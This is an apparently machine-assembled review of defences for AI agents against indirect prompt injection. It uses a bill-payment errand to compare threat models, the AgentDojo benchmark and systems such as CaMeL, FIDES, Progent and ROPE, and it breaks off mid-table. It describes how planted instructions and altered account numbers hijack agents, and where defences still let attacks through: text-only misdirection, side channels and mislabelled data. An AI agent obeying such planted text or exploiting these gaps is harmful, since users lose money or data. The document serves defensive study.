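# Secure-by-design AI agents: what evidence would show that a defence generalises across agent architectures

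## Agents, planted instructions and the meaning of "safe by design"

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a user's task by calling tools in a loop. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like search a mailbox, open a web page or move money. Strangers wrote much of the text those tools return, and a language model cannot reliably tell text it should act on from text it should only read. So anyone who can put text where an agent will read it can try to steer the agent, for example into sending an email or making a payment. Since 2025 researchers have built defences that limit the damage even when an attacker has fooled the model, and several score almost perfectly on the field's usual benchmark. It is much less clear that they would work as well in a different kind of agent, or against an attacker who had studied them.

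### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the user types a request, the harness, meaning the software around the model, builds a prompt from that request, some standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a few facts about the computer it is running on. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, consisting of a tool's name and the arguments to run it with. The harness, not the model, runs the call, then adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

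Tool results therefore end up in the same stream of text as the user's request. Codex labels each message in its prompt with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), but the role only indicates how much weight the message should have, and nothing forces the model to respect it. Each new prompt also contains the whole of the previous one, so a sentence that enters at the third step is still there at the thirtieth, unless the harness has replaced the history with something shorter.

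An attacker who fools the same model in two harnesses may gain a great deal in one and very little in the other. Codex runs its own shell tool, which executes commands on the user's computer, in a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network. Tools that the user connects from outside servers get no such sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. Builders also make different choices about planning, memory and the number of cooperating models. These choices, the harness and the kinds of tool make up an agent's architecture.

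### A bill to pay

Most of the published evidence rests on the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and one of its banking tasks illustrates most of the difficulty. A user asks an assistant to pay the bill in a particular text file. The model requests the file, and the harness returns its contents. The model finds an amount and a payee in the text and requests a transfer with those values. The harness makes the transfer, and the model reports back to the user.

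The user never stated the amount or the payee; the agent took both from the file. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such a request "param-open", meaning that the user names the action and leaves its details to whatever the agent reads. Requests like this are a large part of an assistant's appeal.

Now suppose a stranger could have edited the file and added a passage telling the agent to make a second transfer, to some other account. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content an agent reads in order to make it act against its user's wishes. In a direct injection, the hostile text arrives in the user's own turn. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls the harmful case "agent hijacking" and traces it to builders combining trusted instructions and outside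 data into a single input.

The stranger might instead change only the payee's account number. The file then contains no planted instruction, so a model that ignores all such instructions will still pay the thief. Under a strict definition this is no longer prompt injection, but the user still loses the money, so a defence that stops only planted instructions has not made the errand safe.

### The threat model

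A threat model specifies what a defence may trust and what the attacker can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a threat model it describes as standard. The system prompt and the user's input are trusted, and everything else is untrusted, including web pages, files, emails, tool results, other agents' output and stored memory. The attacker can write to at least one untrusted channel but cannot alter the model's weights or the code that enforces the defence. The defence must protect the integrity of consequential actions and the confidentiality of any data the agent can reach.

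Ma and colleagues draw the same boundary between the agent and the data it reads, but they define the attacker's goal more specifically, as either a tool call the user never asked for or a legitimate call with arguments the attacker chose. In the bill errand, the user, the harness and the bank's tools are trusted, the file is not, and the attacker wants a transfer.

Threat models differ in what the attacker knows and can do. Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole design, including the defence, and can keep refining an attack against it. Ma and colleagues assume one who knows only the general kinds of defence in use and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. AgentDojo's ordinary test cases assume a weaker attacker still. As *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes them, the attacker fills a slot in some outside content and cannot change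 the user's prompt or intervene once the agent has started. Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same defence and both be right if they tested it against different attackers.

The assumption that the user's input is trustworthy is also weaker than it looks, because users paste in text that other people wrote. If a user pastes in the text of the bill, a stranger's words have the user's authority from the start.

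### Three families of defence

An in-model defence aims to make the model itself resist planted instructions. Developers may train the model to give priority to messages from more trusted sources, or the harness may mark untrusted passages with special delimiters or repeat the user's request after every tool result. In the bill errand, the defence succeeds if the model reads the planted demand and still makes the original payment. These defences are easy to adopt because nothing else about the agent has to change. But Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that training a model never to do something yields a statistical guarantee that depends on the inputs and the context. If the defence fails, the attacker can use every tool the agent has.

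A filter is a classifier or second model that screens text for planted instructions. Some filters raise an alarm and stop the run, while others rewrite the text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that passes every tool result through a second language model, which returns it with the suspicious parts removed. Another component removes unneeded private data from the arguments of outgoing calls. Filters depend little on the design of the agent they protect, so they are easy to reuse with other agents. However, they have to recognise the attack, and an account number swapped in by an attacker looks exactly like a legitimate one.

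The third family of defences uses ordinary code outside the model to limit the agent's actions or data flows, whatever the model proposes. The rules this code applies are the policy, and the component that checks each action against them before it takes effect is the reference monitor. The best-known examples are CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, and Progent, which restricts individual tool calls. In the bill example, such code might refuse any transfer to an account outside the user's list of payees, or stop and ask. It does not have to detect that anyone has tampered with the file. But it does need a clean specification of what the agent is supposed to do, as Ma and colleagues observe, and the user in this example has not given one.

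Researchers classify the same defences differently, which can mislead a reader who compares their conclusions. Ma and colleagues class CaMeL and Progent as "system-level" defences, along with methods that train a model to ignore instructions in its data, although the training methods still leave the model to decide whether to follow those instructions. Narisetty and colleagues divide defences into those that work inside the model and its text channel and those that enforce a policy from outside. Christodorescu and colleagues put approval prompts and other user controls in a separate category.

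### Ruling out a class of failure

The idea of "secure by design" is older than language-model agents. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert to software makers from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains it through a flaw that resembles prompt injection. A vulnerable program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so if the visitor types something that looks like part of a command, the database executes it. Developers can try to clean the input first, but the alert calls that approach brittle, hard to apply at scale and often easy to bypass. The better remedy is the parameterised query. The program fixes the command in advance, with gaps for the values, and the database treats anything in a gap as data, even if it looks like a command.

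The remedy removes a whole class of failure through the system's design, whereas input cleaning catches instances one at a time. In *Categorically Unsafe Software*, Lord, Cable and Zabierek, three advisers at the agency, describe the change of habit as moving from asking how to fix one defect to asking how to prevent all similar ones.

*Safe Coding*, a Google technical report (Kern, 2025), defines a program as safe with respect to a given set of bad behaviours if no possible execution exhibits any of them, even when a malicious environment supplies the inputs. Testing cannot establish this, because tests cover only some executions. Google instead confines each risky operation to a small module that must ensure the operation is used correctly, and relies on the programming language's type checker to verify the rest of the code. Kern reports that this has nearly eliminated SQL injection and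 cross-site scripting (in which an attacker's code runs inside someone else's web page) at Google. Because the definition is relative to a set of bad behaviours, a program that is safe with respect to one set may be very unsafe with respect to another.

A structural remedy can also be known without being in place. In August 2026, CISA reviewed two years of vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited belong to types that have recurred almost every year since 2019.

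An agent's model has no separate place for data. A parser can separate commands from values in a database language because the language has a grammar for it, but Narisetty and colleagues stress that natural language has no equivalent. Nobody therefore currently knows how to guarantee that a model is never fooled. It might be possible to guarantee that an agent never pays an account the user has not approved, because a payment is an action and code can check actions. When a defence for agents is secure by design, it rules out a specified list of outcomes like this one, but the model itself can still be fooled.

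### AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates four workplaces, each with its own tools and invented data. Its user tasks are legitimate requests, and its injection tasks are attackers' goals, which range from sending a harmless email to stealing a login code. Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every injection task within each workplace, and each pair is a security case. The office suite's 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks therefore give 240 cases. The first release had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. Version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* (2026) and other recent work use, has 949 security cases.

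| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks, 2024 | Cases, 2024 | Cases, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

All of the growth is in Workspace. Some of it probably comes from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a US government fork of the code that added injection tasks about mass data theft. Workspace supplied 38% of the cases in 2024 and supplies 59% now, so overall averages from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

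The benchmark yields three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it still completes the user's task. The attack success rate is the share in which it carries out the attacker's goal. Short programs compute the scores by comparing the simulated bank or mailbox before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. The scores can overlap, as *SecOPD* notes, so an agent that pays the user's bill and then sends money to the attacker may count towards both utility under attack and the attack success rate.

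A low attack success rate means little unless the agent also completes its users' tasks. In the original tests, Command R+ carried out the attacker's goal in about 1% of cases, against 48% for GPT-4o, but it also completed only 25% of user tasks, against 69%. It was the weaker model and lacked the ability to carry out most attacks. The rate also counts every goal equally, whether the attacker wanted a pointless email or the user's files, and it rests on a single attempt per case. When CAISI repeated attacks on five injection tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

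Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that in several tasks, including the bill errand, the injected text replaces content the agent needs, such as the list of items and amounts to be paid. The agent then cannot complete the task even if it resists the attack. Some of the checks used to score tasks were also too literal, such as one that fails an agent for sending two messages where the programmer expected one. Fixing these faults raised an undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack from about 61% to 72%, so part of the utility loss that earlier papers attributed to attacks was an artefact of the test.

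Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that AgentDojo was "not meant to be a static benchmark", and they made it easy to add new attacks. Most evaluations still use the few hand-written attack templates that came with it, which are older than nearly all of the defences they are now used to test. Evaluators usually choose the strongest template, which assumes that the attacker knows the names of the user and the model. The UK's AI Security Institute hosts a version of AgentDojo in Inspect Evals that includes only this template. *SecPO* (October 2026) also uses it for static tests, but runs adaptive attacks as well.

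The benchmark gives the agent one task and then resets it, so it cannot show what happens when a planted instruction is stored in an agent's memory and stays there until a later session, the case that *Bad Memory* (2026) examines. The original release also has no images. The tools that the user's task requires are enough to carry out the attack in only 17% of its cases. Paying a bill appears to be one of these, since an agent that can transfer money to the electricity company can also transfer it to a thief. The other 83% are easier for any defence that works by removing tools the task does not need.

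### What it would mean for a defence to generalise

AgentDojo's results change with the set-up even when no defence is used. Inspect Evals ran the same GPT-4o model against the same attack template, but with its own agent loop and the newer tasks, and measured an attack success rate of 31%, compared with 48% originally. Benign utility hardly changed. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the attack success rates were only about a point apart, but the agent completed fewer of the user's tasks in the newer set-up, with 83% against 89% without an attack and 72% against 77% under one. Because the loop and the tasks changed together, it is impossible to tell from these figures which mattered, or why the difference appeared in attack success for GPT-4o and in utility for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

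A claim that a defence works always assumes a particular model, harness, set of tools, set of tasks and attacker. The defence generalises if it still protects the agent, with a tolerable loss of utility, when one of these changes. In the bill errand, a different model may cope worse when the monitor refuses a transfer, and abandon the errand. A harness with long-term memory may let a file from last month influence a payment today. If the agent has a command line instead of a transfer tool, a rule about transfers may have nothing to check. The user may ask the assistant to do whatever a letter requires, instead of to pay a bill, so that even the choice of action comes from a stranger's text. The attacker may also have read the paper that describes the defence, a change that has already defeated many filters and in-model defences.

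Evidence that a defence withstands one of these changes does not show that it withstands the others. A defence might survive a determined attacker in AgentDojo's banking tasks but be useless in a web browser, or transfer easily to a new model but fail against the first person who studies its rules. Judging whether a defence generalises requires knowing which of the five changes have been tested, how much each affected attack success and utility, and whether the defence's structure gives a reason to expect the same result in untested agents.

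## How defences outside the model work, and what they assume

Nearly every defence outside the model stops a planted instruction to make a second transfer. The defences differ mainly in how they handle a bill with a changed account number, and in how much useful work the agent can no longer do as a result.

### Keeping the planner away from the bill

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed giving an agent two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads anything a stranger might have written. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them and keeps the untrusted text in named variables.

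In the bill errand, the privileged model receives only the request to pay the bill in a certain file. It instructs the controller to read the file. The controller stores the contents under a name such as VAR1 and returns only the name. The privileged model then requests the payee and the amount in VAR1, so the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the payee as VAR2 and the amount as VAR3. The privileged model requests a transfer of VAR3 to VAR2, and the controller fills in the real values and makes the payment.

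A planted demand for a second transfer reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot make transfers. But a changed account number is still used for the payment, because the privileged model never receives it and the controller does not check it. Planted text could also cause the quarantined model to return the thief's number when the bill still shows the right one. Willison did not notice this weakness in 2023, and Google DeepMind researchers pointed it out two years later, using the example of an assistant that looks up a colleague's address in meeting notes and emails him a document.

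The pattern guarantees that untrusted text never chooses which tool to call. This holds only if the quarantined model's output never enters the privileged model's prompt, apart from answers that the controller can check against a fixed list of categories. Willison worried that developers would accidentally break this rule when adding a later feature, and called the whole solution "pretty bad". The pattern also treats everything the user types or pastes as trusted.

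In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) later listed the dual-model pattern as one of six. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each pattern deliberately rules out some tasks.

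| Pattern | How the agent works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in a tool result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
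| Dual-model | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads | Corrupt values that go into the planned calls |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Corrupt values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query or tool call | Influence that first query or call |

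An action-selector cannot pay the bill because it cannot take the payee from a file. Map-reduce relies on checking the format of each answer, which does not help here because a thief's account number has the same format as the electricity company's. The catalogue's argument rests on ten worked designs, and it does not measure attack success. It lists three suitable patterns for an email and calendar assistant, but only the dual-model pattern for a software engineering agent.

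### CaMeL

CaMeL adds a check on values to the code-then-execute pattern. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the Google DeepMind paper that exposed the dual-model weakness. CaMeL's planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. In the bill example, the program would read the file, have a quarantined model extract the payee and amount in a set format, and pass them to the transfer tool. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

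The interpreter also attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. These record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). If the program computes one value from another, the tags carry over, so a payee extracted from the file is still marked as coming from the file. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, written as a Python function, that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. For example, a policy might let the agent send an email freely if the recipient is trusted, but otherwise require the user's approval (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

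A similar policy for payments would stop the transfer in the bill errand whether the account number belonged to the thief or to the electricity company. The interpreter records that the number came from the file but cannot check whether it is right. Nikolaou and colleagues offer a sample rule that forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted data. Under that rule, nobody can pay a bill from a file without confirming the details another way.

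Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, one of whom helped to design CaMeL, define its guarantees exactly in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). The agent's tool calls must follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, a property they call control-flow integrity. The system must also enforce its policy on every tool call. Untrusted data can still select between branches already in the program. If the program pays overdue bills at once and schedules the rest, the text of a bill can determine whether it is paid now or later, but it cannot add a second payment.

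If CaMeL's policy is empty, only control-flow integrity remains, and the money goes to the account number the attacker substituted. Its protection against that attack therefore comes entirely from a policy that somebody has to write. CaMeL's guarantee also covers only a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it can fail when one CaMeL agent passes instructions to another.

CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies as the call happens. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that these policies cannot naturally express a requirement such as closing every incident ticket before the agent finishes. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program against such rules before any tool runs, and lets the planning model repair a program that fails. It has to approximate loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

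Narisetty and colleagues report that, in the CaMeL paper, an agent using CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attacks of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. The paper's first version, in March 2025, gave 67%. OpenAI had not yet released o3, so the ten-point rise could come from the newer model rather than a better design. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that, for the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. The share of tasks completed also seems to depend heavily on the set-up. When *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 legitimate tasks.

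### FIDES

CaMeL's planner commits to a program before it sees any data. FIDES instead keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Information-flow control tracks labels as data moves and blocks any flow that the policy forbids.

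Each piece of data in FIDES has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which in the richer version lists the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people on both lists may read it. For example, if Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

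A language model complicates this, because it is hard to tell which parts of a prompt affected its answer. FIDES cautiously assumes that all of them did, so an answer inherits the labels of everything in the prompt. If the harness added each tool result to the prompt, one untrusted email would make every later proposal untrusted, and the policy would block most of the agent's work.

FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. If part of a tool result would lower the conversation's integrity, the harness stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can open the variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted. It can instead ask a quarantined model a question about the contents. The harness can restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list, and record this restriction in the label. A policy may then let the agent act on a yes-or-no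 answer, because a single bit can convey very little of a planted instruction.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One permits a consequential tool call only if the call is trusted, and the other permits a call that sends information out only if every recipient is allowed to read that information. In the bill errand, the file's contents go into a variable and a quarantined model extracts the payee and amount, which remain untrusted. The main model's conversation is still trusted when the model requests the transfer. A policy that also requires trusted arguments blocks the payment even when the bill is honest, while one that checks only the decision to call the tool allows the payment even if the account number has been changed. Costa and colleagues assume policies that do not check arguments when they estimate the best score FIDES could achieve with a perfect model.

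When Costa and colleagues tested agents on AgentDojo without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, they counted none against either. The labels and policies were therefore enough to stop the attacks, and hiding data mainly let the agent do more work under those policies. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

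| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Under a policy, FIDES completed on average about eight percentage points more of the tasks than the basic agent, but both completed far fewer than an agent with no policy. FIDES did worse in Travel because the policy already allowed most travel tools in an untrusted conversation, and GPT-4o often struggled with the variables. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES's Travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

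The count of zero successful attacks depended partly on human judgement. AgentDojo's automatic checks recorded 3 successes against FIDES and 20 against the basic agent with policies, but Costa and colleagues reclassified all of them after inspection. In some cases the monitor had blocked the call, and in others the policy allowed the action or the attack changed only some text. No attack broke the policy, but a few did something the attacker wanted.

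### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of rules, such as one that allows messages only to Alice. It does not track data. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it sends the model the reason so that the agent can continue with the rest of the task. This design needs few changes to the agent because the check sits between the agent and its tools.

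The right rules depend on the task, so Progent has a language model draft them. The model writes the first policy from only the user's request and the list of tools, and may propose a new one after a tool result arrives. Because that result could contain planted text, Progent passes the proposal to a solver, a program that can settle certain logical questions exactly, to check whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent adopts a new policy *P*′ automatically only when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). Any other change needs approval from a person or a preset rule. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "monotonic confinement".

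In the bill errand, much depends on the first draft of the policy. If it allows the agent only to read the file, the transfer will need approval, and the approver will have to judge the account number. If it allows transfers to any account, the model may later restrict them to the account number in the file. Progent would accept that change automatically because it removes permissions, even if the number is the thief's. Monotonic confinement holds in both cases because it concerns only whether the agent's permissions can grow. Shi and colleagues say that Progent's scope excludes attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs.

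With GPT-4o as the agent's model, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark with planted instructions, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both. To represent a careless user, Shi and colleagues had an automatic approver accept every request for wider permissions. The results therefore reflect how well GPT-4o wrote the rules and do not test monotonic confinement, which only has an effect when the approver refuses a request.

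When Progent kept its first policy throughout, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules that the model wrote before it had read anything untrusted. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, the rate was zero, and only 6% of policy updates required approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for letting tool results influence the policy, and suggests having a separate, isolated model evaluate the updates. The solver partly addresses this criticism because it detects every expansion of the policy, but a person or a preset rule still has to reject the bad ones.

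### ROPE

In *ROPE* (2026), Ma, Xiao and colleagues, several of whom also built AutoDojo, propose a defence that checks whether each sensitive argument appears in a source the user has reason to trust. Three kinds of source can qualify: the user's own request and account identity, content from an authenticated sender named in the request, and protected records such as a bank's log of the user's past payments.

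Before the task starts, a language model called the router reads the request and decides which of these sources to accept for each sensitive argument. The router receives no untrusted text. As the agent works, ordinary code labels each tool result by origin, which it takes from the platform's metadata and never from the text itself. When the agent proposes a call that would change something or send data out, a verifier searches the accepted sources for the exact value of each sensitive argument. The agent can otherwise read everything and change its plan as it goes.

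In the bill errand, ROPE does not trust the file, even though the user named it, because it is a single block of text that anyone might have edited. If the payee's account number appears nowhere else, ROPE refuses the transfer. In one test by Ma, Xiao and colleagues, an agent downloaded a genuine electricity bill and tried to pay it, but ROPE blocked the payment for this reason.

The result should be better if the user has paid the same company before, because the payment records will contain the company's real account number but not the thief's. If the router accepts past payments as a source, ROPE could then pay an honest bill and refuse an altered one without asking the user.

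Ma, Xiao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a value found only in text an attacker can write will never reach an argument that ROPE guards by origin. They also prove that rewording the attack cannot change the verifier's decision about a given value. Neither result shows that the agent uses the value for the right purpose. Planted text might still lead it to pay the wrong company, chosen from the user's own records. Some arguments, such as the body of an email, have no origin rule because the agent is supposed to write them itself.

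The main tests of ROPE used AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in which the agent often has to revise its plan. Between 0.2% and 0.3% of attacks succeeded with each of four agent models. When there was no attack, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% with no defence. It completed 18.3% with the nearest competitor, DRIFT, which compares the agent's actions with a plan inferred from the request. AutoDojo's adaptive attacks made almost no difference to ROPE, and attacks spread over several steps never succeeded in tests on three of AgentDojo's suites.

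The result depends on a good router, even though an attacker cannot reach it. As the router, Claude Opus 4.8 relaxed the default rules only twice across the 60 tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash relaxed them 67 times and attack success rose to 5.8%. Forbidding routers to relax any rule brought attack success back to zero, but with the cheaper routers the agent completed only 15% to 18% of its tasks.

### What has to be true

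CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE all need correct labels. In their AgentDojo tests of FIDES, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This fairly tests whether the mechanism works, but it gives FIDES information that no real deployment would have. Someone deploying an agent has to guess which fields an attacker might reach. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled fields as trusted, so missing one can be serious.

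Labels can also become wrong while the agent is working. Suppose an agent copies the account number from an altered bill into the user's list of payees. If a later check treats that list as trustworthy, the thief's number will pass. ROPE, by Ma, Xiao and colleagues, prevents this by requiring that any value written to a trusted record either come from the platform itself or pass a check at least as strict as the checks that will later rely on that record. Their proof assumes that whoever deploys ROPE has found every trusted record.

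Correct labels are useful only with a suitable policy. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) uses a proof checker to compare agents with hypothetical versions that never obey untrusted text, to see whether planted instructions leak anything extra. Dongol proves that an agent can be secure in this sense if it permanently loses every tool an injection could use when it first reads untrusted content. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each planted instruction triggers a single call. A payment agent under this rule would lose its transfer tool when it opened the bill. Dongol notes that a monitor that refuses everything also meets this definition of security, so designers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

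The monitor must also see every action. Progent can run as a proxy between the agent and outside tools. This requires no changes to the agent's code, but the proxy cannot check built-in tools that bypass it, which could include the agent's own command line. Developers can cover built-in tools by adding Progent to the agent's code. ROPE requires a complete list of the tools that can change something and of their dangerous arguments, and its guarantee does not cover anything missing from the list. For the tests, a model drew up this list and the researchers reviewed it.

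Finally, the policy depends on tools having clear purposes. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think even a person would struggle to tell these apart without knowing in advance which ones to trust. A different problem arises when a tool returns trusted and untrusted data together. For example, an online shop's order history contains product numbers from the platform and descriptions from sellers. ROPE can treat the numbers as trusted only if the tool separates them from the descriptions.

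### What still gets through

Some attacks do all their damage through text. Ma, Xiao and colleagues examined all 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in their static tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. In 23 of them, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user, without making any harmful tool call. In another 21, the agent included the attacker's content in a message to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague. In the remaining 7, the user had left a sensitive tool-call argument to be set entirely by content the attacker could write.

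The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes attacks that only alter text, and Progent does not cover them either. These attacks can still misdirect payments. If an altered bill leads the agent to show the user the wrong account number and the user then pays by hand, a monitor on the agent's transfers cannot catch the error because the agent made no transfer.

Information can also leak through side channels, where an observer learns something from the agent's behaviour, such as the timing or order of its actions, without receiving the data itself. The CaMeL researchers demonstrated two side channels against their own system. FIDES prevents confidential data from flowing directly to an outsider, who may still infer something about it from the sequence of tool calls if they can see it. Its designers, Costa and colleagues, accept this because closing the gap would mean banning almost every outwardly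 visible action once the agent had read anything confidential.

The problem is harder when untrusted data is supposed to decide what the agent does, as when a user asks it to read a letter and follow the instructions in it. Costa and colleagues found that the right sequence of actions or final answer depended on data in about 44% of AgentDojo's Banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, but in only 5% of Workspace tasks and 10% of Travel tasks. A CaMeL program can include branches for cases the planner expects, and FIDES can let a quarantined model choose from a short list of actions, but neither approach works if the letter contains an instruction nobody anticipated.

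ROPE can allow unexpected steps because it does not fix the plan. In one AgentDyn task, a user told the agent to follow the instructions in John's email about a code repository. DRIFT blocked the first unexpected step, whereas ROPE let the agent proceed and checked the sensitive values. However, ROPE's proofs do not establish whether the actions themselves were appropriate. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for defences outside the model, since nobody has a principled account of which ones an agent can perform safely.

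The usual fallback is to ask the user. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and the CaMeL paper lists user fatigue as a limitation. Progent's 6% figure suggests a system can keep the number of requests fairly low, but it is a share of policy updates on one benchmark and is little evidence of how carefully people would read the requests.

The wording of an approval also matters. In Dongol's example, a user approves a reply, but the system takes this as permission for the next outgoing message, whatever it contains. A planted instruction can make the agent send private data first, which uses up the approval, and the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted. Approving the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can observe the timing may still learn whether the private data matches the approved reply. In the bill errand, exact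 approval would show the user the account number before the money leaves, but the user could catch the theft only if they already knew the right number.

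## Which principles of software security carry over to a language model

These defences are built from reference monitors, labels and minimal permissions, which date from the 1970s, when engineers wanted to let people who did not trust one another share a computer. Each idea works only under certain conditions. An agent easily meets some of these conditions, but nobody yet knows how to make it meet the others.

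### The reference monitor

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted to keep secret and unclassified data on the same machines, and to let people without full clearance write programs on them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's plan for doing this safely. The panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run any program. Keeping outsiders out would not stop such a user, so the defence had to control what running programs could do.

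The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a table of permitted operations. Anderson required that the monitor be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Break-in attempts could not replace that analysis. Every known team that had tried to break into the systems of the day had succeeded, but Anderson pointed out that a failure would have proved little, because the team might have missed a flaw.

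One Honeywell system shows how the requirements work together. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but stopped checking whenever the operating system acted on a program's behalf, so it did not meet the requirement that the check always run. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would close that gap, but the operating system contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

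A language model presents the same choice. If it helps decide which actions to allow, it is part of the monitor, and nobody can completely analyse a program with billions of parameters. If it only proposes actions, its size and unreliability matter much less, because the panel designed the monitor to handle hostile programs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) develops this second option, comparing the model to a computer user who may be tricked and the harness to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to everything else. In the bill errand, the model may request a transfer to anyone, just as a user may type any command, and the harness decides whether to make it.

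### Eight principles and one payment

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) draws eight design principles from experience with shared computers. It describes them as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a closer look. The last column applies each principle to the bill errand.

| Principle | Meaning | In the bill errand |
|---|---|---|
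| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protective part small and simple | A short program checks each transfer |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse whatever no rule permits | The monitor refuses an unknown payee |
| Complete mediation | Check every access | No route to the user's money avoids the monitor |
| Open design | Do not rely on the attacker's ignorance | The check still works if the thief has read its code |
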